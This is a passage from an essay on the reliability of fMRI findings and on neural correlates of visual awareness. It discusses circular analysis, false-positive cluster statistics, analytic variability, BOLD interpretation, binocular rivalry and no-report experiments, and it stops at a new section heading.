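Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, called this the nonindependence error. It is also known as circular analysis or double dipping. To illustrate it, they compared the temperature at a weather station in Alaska with the prices of 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. By picking out the stocks that happened to match, they got a correlation of −0.87.

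They had become suspicious because some published correlations looked too big to be possible. An unreliable measurement cannot correlate perfectly with anything, and the expected ceiling is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure A × reliability of measure B)

Reliability is how well a measure correlates with itself when repeated. Vul and colleagues put it at about 0.8 for good questionnaires and 0.7 for activity in voxels, so even a perfect link between a trait and a brain area should produce a correlation just under 0.75. Yet a famous study of 13 people who were left out of a computer game reported a correlation of 0.88 between their distress and activity in the anterior cingulate.

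Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 papers how they had calculated their correlations, and 53 answered. Of these, 28 had picked voxels because they correlated with the trait, then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data.

The paper had circulated under the title "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", which the researchers it criticised disliked. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager replied in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009). They argued that searching the whole brain for correlated voxels is a single, valid test, and that the correlation reported afterwards only describes the result. They also argued that noise alone would rarely produce large correlations in samples of the usual size, and estimated that the correlations were inflated by about 0.12, which they considered modest.

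The first point is right, and Vul and colleagues accepted in their *Reply to comments* (2009) that a properly corrected search can find voxels with a real link. But researchers had also treated the size of the correlations as a finding. A 2005 paper by Eisenberger, Lieberman and Satpute compared one such correlation with a questionnaire, and concluded that the brain measure explained nearly five times as much of the variation between people.

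The number of noise voxels that would pass a correlation of 0.8 depends on the sample size. With 18 people, the average in the survey, fewer than one in 10,000 would pass, compared with about 18 in 10,000 with 12 people. Vul and colleagues found that the studies reporting correlations of 0.8 averaged 12 people and never had more than 16. They knew of only one reanalysis with independent data, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to 0.56, cutting the variation explained from 66 percent to 31 percent. One case is weak evidence for the size of the inflation, but nobody in the exchange disputed that the correlations were inflated.

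Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but mostly blamed small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. In a small sample, only a very large correlation can pass a strict threshold, so the published correlations are very large.

Circular selection can also create false differences between groups. Vul and colleagues describe a study of jealousy in which activity in the insula correlated with jealousy about emotional infidelity at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. The pattern was reversed in a region of the temporal lobe. The researchers had found the first region by searching the men's data and the second by searching the women's, so noise alone could have produced both results. Researchers comparing people with vivid imagery to people with none could make the same mistake.

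### A dead salmon and three million fake experiments

Noise in a brain scan can look like activity. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead fish in a scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion the people were feeling. They compared the periods with and without photographs, using a threshold that noise passes one time in a thousand in any given voxel. They found a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column.

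A human brain fills about 60,000 voxels, so this threshold would let through about 60 of them by chance even if there were no real effect. One common correction limits the familywise error rate, the chance of even one false positive anywhere in the brain, usually to 5 percent. Another limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported. Either correction removed all the apparent activity in the salmon, even when Bennett and colleagues relaxed the limit to 25 percent.

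Every major software package already included corrections for multiple comparisons that worked, so it is unfair to cite the dead salmon study against fMRI as a whole. But researchers did not always use these corrections. In 2008, 193 of 260 relevant papers in the journal *NeuroImage* used them. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 posters did.

A correction only works if the software has a realistic model of noise. Correcting voxel by voxel is strict enough to miss real activity, so many researchers test clusters instead. They set a threshold for single voxels, such as p = 0.01, and then test whether a group of neighbouring voxels that pass it is bigger than noise would produce. To do this, the software must estimate how similar the noise is in nearby voxels.

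Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested the cluster statistics used in group studies on real scans of healthy people at rest. They drew groups at random and analysed the scans as if the people had performed a task, so any cluster the software reported was a false positive. They did this three million times with the three main packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. If the tests had worked, about 5 percent of the analyses would have reported a cluster. In an earlier version of the work, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), the rate was as high as 60 percent.

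The packages assumed that the similarity between voxels falls off with distance along a bell curve. In real scans it extends further, so noise makes bigger clusters than this model predicts. The packages also assumed that the noise is equally smooth across the brain, but its smoothness varies. The error was worst when the first threshold was lenient (p = 0.01) and much smaller when it was strict (p = 0.001). Voxel-by-voxel tests did not have this problem, and neither did permutation tests in comparisons between two groups. Permutation tests shuffle the group labels thousands of times to measure how large a cluster the actual data produce by chance.

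The paper became famous for a sentence that questioned the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the number in existence. In *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog, Nichols explained that the sentence was badly worded. The journal first refused to correct it because the problem was one of interpretation, not fact, but later agreed. The corrected sentence questions "a number of fMRI studies" and mentions weakly significant results in particular. In *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols estimated that at least 10 percent of 23,000 published studies had used the worst setting. According to Discover's *Cluster Failure*, Nichols also estimated that another 33 percent had made no statistical correction at all, a larger problem that got fewer headlines.

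The software's developers objected. *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017), from the AFNI team, called the conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist" for concentrating on the highest error rates. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, by Flandin and Friston of the SPM group, said that cluster tests fail only with a lenient first threshold, and that this was already well known. Flandin and Friston also objected that Eklund and colleagues had given everyone the same pretend task, which might have picked up something the volunteers really had in common. Another critic said the pretend tasks were unrealistic. When Eklund and colleagues repeated the analysis with two pretend tasks and with timings that differed from person to person, the error rates did not fall. In one of the three datasets, the standard cluster tests still gave too many false positives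 with the strict threshold, so the problem does not seem to be limited to lenient thresholds.

Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016) also defends old studies by noting that a 70 percent chance of at least one false positive does not mean that 70 percent of positives are false. A study might report ten real clusters and one false one, but someone who reads only the published map cannot tell which one is false.

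### Seventy teams, one dataset

Even an analyst who avoids outright errors has to make dozens of choices, such as how much to smooth the images and how to correct for head movement. In 2020 Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues reported on 70 teams that analysed the same scans. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, the scans came from 108 people making decisions that involved risk, and each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a certain brain region was active in relation to a certain feature of the task.

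No two teams analysed the data in the same way. On one question, 84 percent of the teams answered yes, and on three others only about 6 percent did. On the remaining five, between 21 and 37 percent answered yes, so the published answer would have depended on which team wrote the paper. The teams' brain maps were often much more alike than their answers. Two teams with nearly the same map can give opposite answers if a region falls just above one team's threshold and just below the other's.

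Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) say in *HCP Multi-Pipeline* that researchers still do not know which analysis choices matter most. They have published results from 24 typical analyses of the same 1,080 people so that others can investigate the question.

Decoding offers some protection, since a poor analysis will usually predict new trials poorly. However, an experimenter who tries 24 analyses and reports the best score has made another circular selection, among analyses instead of voxels.

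### Brain differences between people

The researcher with the vividness questionnaire was doing a small brain-wide association study, which looks for links between differences in people's brains and differences in their traits. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, measured the strength of these links in three datasets totaling about 50,000 people. For traits such as cognitive ability and mental health, the median correlation was 0.01. The strongest 1 percent were above 0.06, and the largest they could replicate was 0.16. A typical study in the field had about 25 people.

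With 25 people, a correlation must reach about 0.40 to pass the usual 5 percent significance test. If the true correlation is 0.06, the study will usually miss it, and any significant estimate will be at least six times too big. Yarkoni made the same argument in 2009 using simulations. An 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.16 requires about 300 people. For 0.06 it requires about 2,200, and more after correcting for tests across thousands of voxels.

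Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied that the most pessimistic estimates apply to testing voxels one at a time. A model that combines many regions into one prediction can pick up a stronger link and replicate with fewer people. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, argue that researchers can also improve replicability through study design, for example by recruiting people who differ more in the trait.

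Neither reply does much to defend a study that correlates single voxels with a questionnaire in 16 people. But the numbers from Marek and colleagues concern differences between people in broad traits. They do not apply to the large response that a flashing pattern produces in the visual cortex of nearly everyone.

### What a rise in BOLD means

Suppose now that the statistics are sound and the BOLD signal really did rise. In a 2008 review in *Nature*, the neurophysiologist Nikos Logothetis argued that the main limits on interpreting this come from how the brain is wired, so better scanners will not remove them. Neurons excite one another and also inhibit one another, and both take energy. An area in which inhibition keeps the neurons quiet might therefore light up. Nor can the signal easily separate the processing of a picture from a general change in arousal. Logothetis added that the size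 of the signal is a poor guide to how much more active one area is than another. (Binocular rivalry, where BOLD in V1 follows what a person sees more closely than the spikes do, is the best-known example in vision.)

Vision scientists have done much of the work of checking the fMRI signal, because they already knew a lot about the visual system from studying animals. *What has vision science taught us about functional MRI?* (Himmelberg, Gardner and Winawer, 2022) describes how they used that knowledge to answer basic questions about fMRI as a measuring tool.

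The latest challenge concerns the link between BOLD and oxygen. The standard interpretation assumes that when neurons work harder, blood flow rises by more than oxygen use. An equation known as the Davis model gives the BOLD change for any combination of the two:

BOLD change = M × [1 − F^(α−β) × O^β]

F is blood flow and O is oxygen use, each as a multiple of its starting value, and M, α and β are constants that describe the tissue. Recent experiments give M = 5.5 percent, α = 0.23 and β = 1.3. With these values, if oxygen use rises by 12 percent and flow by 40 percent, BOLD rises by about 1.1 percent. If flow rises by only 5 percent instead, BOLD falls by about 0.5 percent, even though the neurons might be equally active in both cases.

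Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, looked for voxels where the BOLD signal and oxygen use change in opposite directions. They scanned 40 people who did arithmetic, recalled events from their lives, or did an easy letter task for comparison. They used additional MRI measurements to estimate blood flow and the fraction of oxygen that tissue takes from the blood, then multiplied these together with the blood's oxygen content to calculate oxygen use. In about 40 percent of voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. During arithmetic, this was true of 31 percent of the voxels where BOLD rose and 66 percent of those where it fell. A replication with ten people also found 40 percent overall.

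The percentages count voxels by direction only, so a tiny opposite change counts as much as a big one. The calculation also makes false mismatches more likely. A rise in BOLD means less deoxygenated blood, which the method treats as a sign that the tissue is taking a smaller fraction of the oxygen. If the scanner misses the increase in flow, which is hard to measure in a single voxel, the estimate of oxygen use falls and the voxel is counted as a mismatch. Epp and colleagues knew this and repeated the count using stricter sets of voxels, such as those with significant changes in flow or oxygen use. Between 11 and 29 percent of the BOLD rises were still mismatches, as were between 68 and 78 percent of the falls.

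The result is therefore much more worrying for falls in BOLD than for rises. Averaged over all the voxels where BOLD rose, blood flow increased by 6.5 percent and oxygen use by 3.1 percent, which is the textbook pattern. Where BOLD fell, neither changed reliably. *Task-evoked deactivations* supports the same conclusion. It used PET to measure the use of glucose, the brain's main fuel, during a card-sorting task. Glucose use rose in visual cortex, where BOLD also rose, but it also rose in the posterior cingulate, where BOLD stayed flat or fell.

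Epp and colleagues did not test seeing, and the older PET studies that established the standard interpretation were done largely in sensory cortex. Taking a rise in visual cortex when a picture appears as a sign of increased neural activity is about as safe as interpreting BOLD gets. A fall is harder to interpret. *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI* cites evidence that falls reflect inhibition, but also reports in which they came with large increases in neural activity. If BOLD drops in part of V1 while a person imagines a scene, we can't safely conclude that the neurons there have become less active.

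### Which vision studies are most exposed

The safest designs scan a few people for a long time. If a volunteer sees each picture 100 times, averaging cuts the random noise to a tenth, and each additional volunteer replicates the whole experiment. Testing a decoder on held-out trials also guards against circularity. Decoding can work despite the mismatch between BOLD and oxygen use, because a pattern that reliably accompanies red squares predicts red squares whatever changes in the blood produced it. The mismatch matters only when researchers use the signal to infer what the neurons were doing.

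The test data must play no part in choosing voxels or training the classifier. An experimenter who uses all the trials to pick the 25 voxels that best separate red from green, and only then divides the trials into training and test sets, can score far above chance even when the data are pure noise. Trials from the same scanner run also share slow drifts in the signal, so holding out whole runs is safer.

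Small studies that correlate differences in people's brains with differences in their experience are the most prone to unreliable results. Each person contributes only one data point, however long they spend in the scanner. People's BOLD responses also differ for reasons unrelated to what they see. Vul and colleagues mention coffee, fast breathing and dietary fat, all of which affect the signal and could easily vary with a trait such as anxiety.

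Researchers who cannot recruit hundreds of people can at least choose their brain region before looking at the questionnaire scores. Vul and colleagues also recommend finding the voxels with half of each person's scans and measuring the correlation with the other half. This avoids the bias from noise that differs between scans, but both halves come from the same 16 people. If the people with strong responses in some voxel happen to have high scores, the correlation will appear in both halves, and researchers will need to test new volunteers to find out that it was luck.

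## Experiments in which the picture stays the same and the experience changes

Visual cortex responds to pictures strongly enough that researchers can measure the response reliably in a single volunteer. But in ordinary viewing, the picture and the experience change together. To separate them, experimenters keep the picture the same and wait for the experience to change.

Suppose a volunteer watches an unchanging display for three minutes and sees a face for some of that time and a house for the rest. The display cannot explain a difference in brain activity between the face and house periods, and neither can differences between people, because both periods come from one person in one session. This makes the design the strongest for tracking experience within one person, though attention and button presses may still change with the experience.

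### Binocular rivalry

The most popular version of this experiment uses binocular rivalry. An experimenter uses mirrors or coloured glasses to show each eye a different picture in the same place, such as a face to the left eye and a house to the right. The brain normally fuses the slightly different views from the two eyes, but a face and a house are too different to fuse. The volunteer instead sees the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again, and cannot predict when the next switch will come. Both pictures stay on the screen throughout. Researchers call the picture the volunteer does not currently see the suppressed picture.

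The volunteer holds down one button while seeing the face and another while seeing the house. During many switches, patches of both pictures are visible at once, so some experiments add a third button for mixtures. In one study of three people, discussed below, mixtures took up between 10 and 28 percent of the time. Because the blood response is slow, the experimenter then shifts the record of button presses by a few seconds and averages the signal around all the switches of one kind.

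Most studies also include a replay, in which the experimenter actually removes one picture and shows the other, with timings taken from the volunteer's button presses. If activity in a brain area changes as much during rivalry as during the replay, the area responds to a suppressed picture as it would to an absent one. If it changes half as much, the suppressed picture still affects that area.

For more control over the timing, experimenters can show a picture to one eye for about a second, then add a different picture to the other eye while keeping the first in view. The viewer usually sees only the new picture for a moment, an effect known as flash suppression. *Neural processing of visual information under interocular suppression* (Sterzer, Stein and colleagues, 2014) reviews a stronger variant, continuous flash suppression, in which bright, busy patterns flashed to one eye can hide a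 fainter picture shown to the other for seconds or even minutes.

### Following the percept in a scanner

Tong, Nakayama and colleagues (1998), in *Binocular rivalry and visual awareness in human extrastriate cortex*, showed a face to one of each volunteer's eyes and a house to the other. They measured activity in two regions on the underside of the brain, the fusiform face area, which responds most to faces, and the parahippocampal place area, which responds most to houses and scenes. When the volunteers' perception changed from house to face, activity rose in the face area and fell in the place area.

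These changes were as large as those produced by really alternating the pictures, which suggested that the competition between the pictures was over before signals reached the face area. *Neural correlates of the contents of visual awareness in humans* (Rees, 2007) gives a reason to doubt this. Philipp Sterzer, John-Dylan Haynes and Geraint Rees used binocular suppression to hide faces and houses from five people. The average signal in the face area did not respond to the hidden pictures, but a decoder using the fine pattern across the area's voxels could distinguish hidden faces from hidden houses well above chance. Because the pattern held information about pictures people did not see, a reverse inference from it to "this person is seeing a face" would have been wrong.

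V1 has no separate regions for faces and houses, and neurons that prefer one picture sit in the same voxels as neurons that prefer the other. In 2000 Alex Polonsky and colleagues got round this by using contrast to tell the pictures apart. The BOLD signal in V1 rises with a picture's contrast, so they showed one eye a faint red grating (a pattern of stripes) and the other a green grating with about four times the contrast. If V1 activity reflected what the volunteer saw, the signal should rise whenever they saw green and fall whenever they saw red. Three people took part, and judging by their initials, two of them co-wrote the paper.

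The signal rose and fell as predicted. Its swings were 45 to 83 percent as large as in the replay, with an average of 56 percent. The figures for the next visual areas were similar or lower (42 percent in V2, 46 in V3 and 51 in V4), so the effect did not grow along the visual pathway, although many people had expected it to.

Polonsky and colleagues did not expect 100 percent, because a suppressed picture still has effects. For example, a moving pattern that a person cannot see may still leave a motion aftereffect, the illusory drift that people see after staring at movement. Their volunteers also pressed the button for a grating as soon as it filled three quarters of the display, so parts of the other grating were sometimes still visible.

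The result does not show where rivalry begins. Rivalry might be resolved in V1, which then sends the outcome to later areas, or in later areas, which then send signals back to V1. fMRI is too slow to distinguish these sequences. Tong, Meng and Blake concluded in *Neural bases of binocular rivalry* that the pictures compete at several stages, including some where the signals from the two eyes are still separate.

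Haynes and Rees then tried to predict the percept from moment to moment. In their 2005 experiment, one eye saw a rotating red grating and the other a rotating blue one. V1 contains alternating strips of cortex that respond more strongly to the left or the right eye. The strips are much narrower than a voxel but irregular, so each voxel contains slightly more of one kind than the other. A decoder can add up these small biases across hundreds of voxels. Rees reproduces traces for four people, in which the decoder's output switches in step with the reported percept over about two and a half minutes.

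The baseline for such a trace is rarely exactly 50 percent. For example, one of Polonsky's volunteers saw the green grating 59 percent of the time, excluding periods of mixed perception.

Haynes and Rees also trained a decoder on scans from stable viewing, when one eye saw a grating and nothing competed with it. This decoder was not trained on any reports, but it could predict the reports that people gave during rivalry, so it had not merely learned to detect preparations for pressing the left or right button.

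The decoder used different information in different areas, however. In V1 it relied mainly on which eye was dominant, while in later areas it relied on the colour the person saw. People usually cannot tell which eye a picture comes from. The eye signals in V1 matched experience only because each colour was always shown to the same eye. If the experimenter had swapped the gratings between the eyes, a decoder relying on those signals would have output "red" when the person saw blue.

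fMRI decoders of this kind work on one person at a time, because nobody's eye strips are arranged like anybody else's. Kristian Sandberg and colleagues tested in 2013 whether a decoder could carry over to another person. They used MEG while people experienced rivalry between a face and a grating. Signals between about 120 and 320 milliseconds after the pictures appeared predicted which one the person saw, with peaks near 180 and 260 milliseconds. Visual areas gave better predictions than frontal and parietal ones, though prediction was possible from those too. Around the peaks, a decoder trained on one person also worked on another. MEG picks up a coarse pattern over the whole head, and the response to faces near 170 milliseconds is much the same in most people, which probably explains the success. A decoder that can separate "face" from "grating" in a stranger knows nothing about how the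 face looks to them.

### Scans and neurons give different answers

Electrode recordings in monkeys gave very different results for V1. In 1996 David Leopold and Nikos Logothetis published a study of monkeys that had learned to press levers to indicate which of two rival pictures they saw. Haynes, in *An Information-Based Approach to Consciousness*, describes how this study and a follow-up with faces and sunburst patterns changed the field. Only about 20 percent of neurons in V1 and V2 changed their firing with the monkey's percept, compared with about 40 percent in the middle stages of the visual system and about 90 percent in the inferior temporal cortex, where neurons respond to complex shapes. In the middle stages, some neurons fired more when the monkey reported seeing the picture that normally excited them less.

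Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The monkey studies counted neurons that passed a test of statistical significance, while the BOLD signal pools the activity of all the neurons in a voxel, whether or not any of them would pass the test alone. Polonsky and colleagues therefore used the monkey data to calculate the average change in firing during rivalry, as a share of the change when the pictures really alternated.

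| Area | BOLD in people | Average firing in monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 56% | 33% |
| V2 | 42% | 23% |
| V4 | 51% | 27% |

On this fairer comparison, V1's share is now about as high as those of V2 and V4 in both columns. But the BOLD effect is still nearly twice as large as the firing effect in every row. The monkey figures come from only 30 neurons in V1, 21 in V2 and 65 in V4, and human brains may differ from monkey brains.

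In 2008, Alexander Maier and colleagues avoided comparing different species by measuring both BOLD and electrical activity in V1 of the same two monkeys. When the experimenters showed a picture and then took it away, all the signals rose and fell together. When they made the monkeys stop seeing a picture that was still on the screen, the BOLD signal fell, and so did the slow electrical fluctuations that mostly reflect incoming signals, but the neurons kept firing as before. *Does V1 response suppression initiate binocular rivalry?* (Carlson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) still describes the cause of this discrepancy as unclear.

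One explanation is that later areas, where the percept is more settled, send signals back to V1 that change its blood supply but have little effect on its output. A V1 scan would then be a good sign of what a person sees because the V1 signal and the experience both depend on activity elsewhere.

The mismatch also appears in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes to V1. Human fMRI studies found very large changes there during rivalry. Lankow and Usrey (2022), in *Contextual Modulation of Feedforward Inputs to Primary Visual Cortex*, recorded from single neurons in the nucleus in two alert macaques while a pattern in one eye competed with a pattern in the other. They had designed the experiment to detect small effects and found none. Three people viewing the same display saw the test pattern only about 40 percent of the time, so the display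 did produce rivalry.

The small change in V1 firing doesn't have to reflect experience either. *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex* (Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues, 2014) reported a small but significant change in V1 during flash suppression in both awake and anaesthetised macaques. An anaesthetised monkey presumably sees neither picture, so at least part of the effect must come from the way V1 combines signals from the two eyes, and would occur without any visual experience.

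Carlson and colleagues tested a more specific idea, that rivalry begins with a general drop in V1 firing. When conflicting gratings reached both eyes at once, V1 in their two macaques did respond less to the two gratings than to one, between 150 and 250 milliseconds afterwards. When the second grating came 800 milliseconds after the first, as in flash suppression, there was no such drop, and the initial response was larger than when both eyes saw the same grating. Since flash suppression also leads to rivalry, a general drop in V1 cannot be necessary for it. They suggest that fatigue in the neurons that responded to the first grating may start rivalry instead.

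### Attention or visibility

People tend to attend to what they can see. If attention raises activity in V1, that activity may appear to track the percept when it is actually tracking attention. Polonsky and colleagues reported that their volunteers found both gratings equally engaging, but the study did not control attention directly.

In 2011, Masataka Watanabe and colleagues tested all four combinations of a target being visible or invisible and attended or unattended. They used continuous flash suppression with patterns that only partly overlapped the target, which let them identify the area of V1 that responded to the target alone. Volunteers saw the target when it and the flashing patterns went to the same eye, but not when they went to different eyes. In half of the trials, the volunteers attended to the target and reported whether they could see it. In the other half, they did a demanding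 task with letters at the centre of the screen.

Watanabe and colleagues found that attention raised the V1 signal whether or not the target was visible, and that visibility made no detectable difference to it. They concluded that earlier studies had probably mistaken the effect of attention for an effect of awareness.

Sterzer and colleagues were not persuaded. Each volunteer did six to nine runs, with one 16-second trial per condition per run. That is very little data by the standards of the field, so a small effect of visibility could easily have gone unnoticed. The volunteers may also have called a target "invisible" when it was only less clear than the others.

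In 2013 Shlomit Yuval-Greenberg and David Heeger ran a similar experiment with far more data. Even while volunteers were busy with a task at the centre of the screen, V1 responded more to a target shown to the same eye as the flashing patterns than to one shown to the other eye. When the target was invisible, V1 responded no more than it did to the flashing patterns alone. So attention does not explain all of the earlier effect.

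Yuval-Greenberg and Heeger also used targets with a higher contrast, which the flashing patterns could not fully hide, and V1 again responded less when the patterns were in the other eye. The difference in V1 therefore appeared even when the volunteers could see the target in both conditions. They took this to mean that the patterns weaken the target's signal early on, and that a weak enough signal goes unseen. On this reading, V1 activity reflects one of the causes of seeing. Sterzer and colleagues add that suppression has a subtle effect on V1 compared with its effect on responses to objects in later areas.

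### Removing the button press

During rivalry, activity in the frontal and parietal lobes also rises around the moment of a switch. Zaretskaya and Narinyan (2014), in *Introspection, attention or awareness?*, point out that this activity seems to be the same whatever the pictures are, whereas the temporal areas that respond depend on what the pictures show, for example faces or houses. Because frontal activity was stronger in rivalry than in replays, many researchers concluded that the frontal lobe helps cause the switch, or even that it is necessary for conscious vision.

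The volunteers in most of these experiments were also monitoring and reporting their own experience. To find out how much this mattered, Stefan Frässle and colleagues (2014) inferred what people saw without asking them. They showed one eye a grating moving left and the other a grating moving right. When people watch something drift steadily past, their eyes follow it slowly and then jump back, a reflex called optokinetic nystagmus. As *The No-Report Paradigm* explains, the direction of the slow movement shows which grating the person sees. Frässle and colleagues first checked that the reflex matched people's button-press reports, then scanned people who watched without reporting.

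According to *The exclusionary approach to consciousness*, the frontal activity specific to rivalry almost disappeared when people watched passively, but activity in occipital and parietal areas remained. Frässle and colleagues concluded that the frontal activity reflected reporting and introspection and did not drive the switches in perception.

Finger movements cannot be the explanation, since people pressed buttons in the replay too. But real switches are patchier than replayed ones, so deciding when a real switch has happened probably takes more thought, and passive viewers do not have to make that decision.

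In 1999 Erik Lumer and Rees scanned people during rivalry without asking them to report what they saw, and found that activity in visual areas was still closely coupled to activity in several frontal and parietal regions. Although this seems to conflict with the result from Frässle and colleagues, the two may be compatible, since Lumer and Rees measured whether activity in different areas rose and fell together, while Frässle and colleagues measured whether activity was higher at a switch than in a replay.

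Safavi, Kapoor and colleagues (2014), who give the frontal lobe a role in experience, warned in *Is the frontal lobe involved in conscious perception?* against discarding relevant evidence along with the confounds. They cited electrode recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, in which the activity of some neurons followed the visible picture even though the animals did not have to report it. The BOLD signal could fail to show this activity if neurons that respond more strongly to one picture are mixed in with neurons that respond more strongly to the other.

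Naber and Brascamp (2015), in *Is the Frontal Lobe Involved in Conscious Perception?*, replied that the two sides were discussing different things. The Frässle study, which Naber had worked on, was about what happens when perception switches, while the monkey recordings were about what the animal sees between switches. Frontal neurons could carry information about the content of a percept without helping to change it. This seems right, and it means the disappearance of frontal activity in Frässle's passive viewers settles less than it first appeared to.

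Matthias Michel and Jorge Morales object to the argument that frontal activity merely reflects reports. In a typical experiment on faint pictures, people press a button on every trial, one for "seen" and another for "not seen", so the act of reporting cannot explain why frontal activity is higher when they saw something. Their opponents can answer that the reports differ in content, because a person who saw a face has something to identify, remember and be confident about, unlike a person who saw nothing. An experiment has to remove these differences, and taking away the button may not be enough to do that.

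Stockart and colleagues raise the same worry about designs without report. People with no task in the scanner still think about what they see, and they may also attend less and so see less, which would weaken any effect. An absence of frontal activity is therefore hard to interpret. Electrode studies in other animals have found clear prefrontal activity in tasks without report, which fMRI and scalp EEG had not readily shown.

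Their July 2026 review also describes their own experiment with electrodes inside the skulls of 29 patients with epilepsy. The patients looked for very faint faces, and a decoder learned to distinguish faces they reported seeing from faces they missed. In a second task, where patients had to wait before answering, the decoder still worked in every region tested. In a third task, patients gave no answers, and the experimenters varied the strength of the faces instead. The decoder could distinguish strong from weak faces only in the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain. This is good evidence that activity there is more than a by-product of reporting, but weaker evidence that it reflects experience, because the picture itself changed in the third task. The team does not take the decoder's failure in frontal and parietal areas as proof that those areas are uninvolved.

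### When the task changes the correlate

The argument about reports depends on the assumption that one correlate of seeing will remain once the confounds are gone. Andersen, Vinding and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption in *Task requirements affect the neural correlates of consciousness*. They flashed pairs of letters for 33 milliseconds, followed by a grey mask that made them hard to see, and recorded MEG from 36 people. One group of 19 had to say whether the letters were identical, and the other 17 had to say whether they were the same type, both vowels or both consonants. After each trial everybody rated how clearly they had seen the letters, on a four-point scale from "no experience" to "clear experience".

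Between 100 and 400 milliseconds, activity in the occipital lobe rose as people comparing shapes saw the letters more clearly, but fell as people judging vowels and consonants did. Frontal activity between 400 and 700 milliseconds also depended on the task. As predicted, the step from "no experience" to "weak glimpse" made more difference in the vowel task, but the step from "almost clear" to "clear" unexpectedly made more difference in the shape task.

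A decoder trained on the shape group's occipital activity to predict how clearly people see letters would tend to get the order backwards in the vowel group, even though both groups saw the same letters and used the same rating scale.

This result has several possible explanations. The vowel task was harder, and people did it more slowly and less accurately, although Andersen and colleagues compared differences between ratings to reduce the influence of that. People comparing shapes may have attended to edges, and people looking for vowels may have attended only to what they needed to identify a letter. The letters may even have looked different to the two groups, in which case the correlate changed because the experience did. The ratings cannot rule this out, since two people may choose "clear experience" for experiences that are clear in different ways. The two groups also had different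 people in them, with fewer than 20 in each, so some of the difference could be chance.

### The timing of a switch

EEG and electrodes inside the skull can show when brain activity begins to follow what a person perceives, which fMRI cannot. Luck Lab's *EEG Decoding of Conscious versus Unconscious Representations During Binocular Rivalry* describes a 2025 experiment by Krisst and Luck. On every trial, they showed a different orientation to each eye, and people reported which one they could see. Krisst and Luck then tried to decode both orientations from the same stretch of EEG.

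Each trial included both a seen and an unseen orientation, so changes in alertness between trials cannot explain a difference between them. From about 160 milliseconds, the decoders identified the seen orientation more accurately than the unseen one. Krisst and Luck take this as support for the view that conscious perception arises early, though they do not think it refutes theories that place it later. Attention could still explain the difference, since people can hardly avoid attending to the grating they see.

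Electrodes in patients' brains have recorded changes well before the patients reported a switch. In *Human single neuron activity precedes emergence of conscious perception*, neurons in the medial temporal lobe that responded to a particular picture changed their firing about one second before the patient reported that it had appeared. Neurons in the medial frontal lobe changed their firing about two seconds before the report, but in the same way whichever picture was coming. Stockart and colleagues cite a similar result from the side of the occipital lobe, where researchers could decode the category of the next picture as early as 1.5 seconds before the report.

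A decoder reading those neurons would output "face" while the patient was still reporting a house. Stockart and colleagues read this as a sign that the neurons represent the coming picture unconsciously. Slow reactions are a poor explanation, because no such early activity preceded switches that the experimenters produced by changing the picture itself. But the experience may also change gradually during rivalry, with patches of face showing through the house, and patients may wait until the face is nearly complete before pressing the button. In that case the neurons would be tracking the experience, and the button press would come late. More detailed reports of the mixtures would help to decide between the two explanations.

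### What a match between activity and percept supports

A decoder calibrated on one person's rivalry strongly supports the narrow inference that the person is now seeing the red grating and not the blue one, because only two percepts are likely and the experimenter has tested the decoder on both. But if the person closed their eyes and thought about a beach, the decoder would still output red or blue.

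In fMRI, signals in the thalamus, V1, V2, V4 and the face area all follow what the person perceives. They cannot all be the minimal activity sufficient for seeing a face, so a match between activity and experience does not show that the activity is the neural correlate of the experience.

Haynes proposes the stricter requirement that an area must have at least as many distinguishable states as the experiences it is meant to explain. An area with only five states, for example, cannot account for the differences between ten experiences. Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex follow rivalry best, but many respond to a shape regardless of its colour or brightness. They might explain why a monkey sees a sunburst at one moment and a face at the next, but they cannot explain why the sunburst looks yellow and not red, even though the colour comes and goes with the picture. A scan could likewise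 track every switch between a face and a house without showing anything about the colour of the house.

Two of the researchers behind the contrast experiment in V1 later became cautious about the whole method. In *Can binocular rivalry reveal neural correlates of consciousness?*, Blake, Brascamp and Heeger (2014) doubt that a link between activity and percept in rivalry will hold for other pictures and other kinds of perception. They also doubt that even a causal link would make the activity a correlate of consciousness. Rivalry needs some process that settles which picture wins, and activity in that process would match the percept at every switch. But the process might play no part in perception when both eyes see the same picture.

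## Reading pictures, illusions, imagery and dreams from brain activity

Rivalry decoders choose between two pictures supplied by the experimenter. Since 2005, researchers have widened the choice to eight line orientations, then hundreds of photographs, then any picture a computer can generate. Most of these decoders learn from stimulus labels, so their successes mainly show how well a scan reveals what was on the screen. Illusions, imagery and dreams test whether the decoders also track experience.

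### Line orientations and photographs

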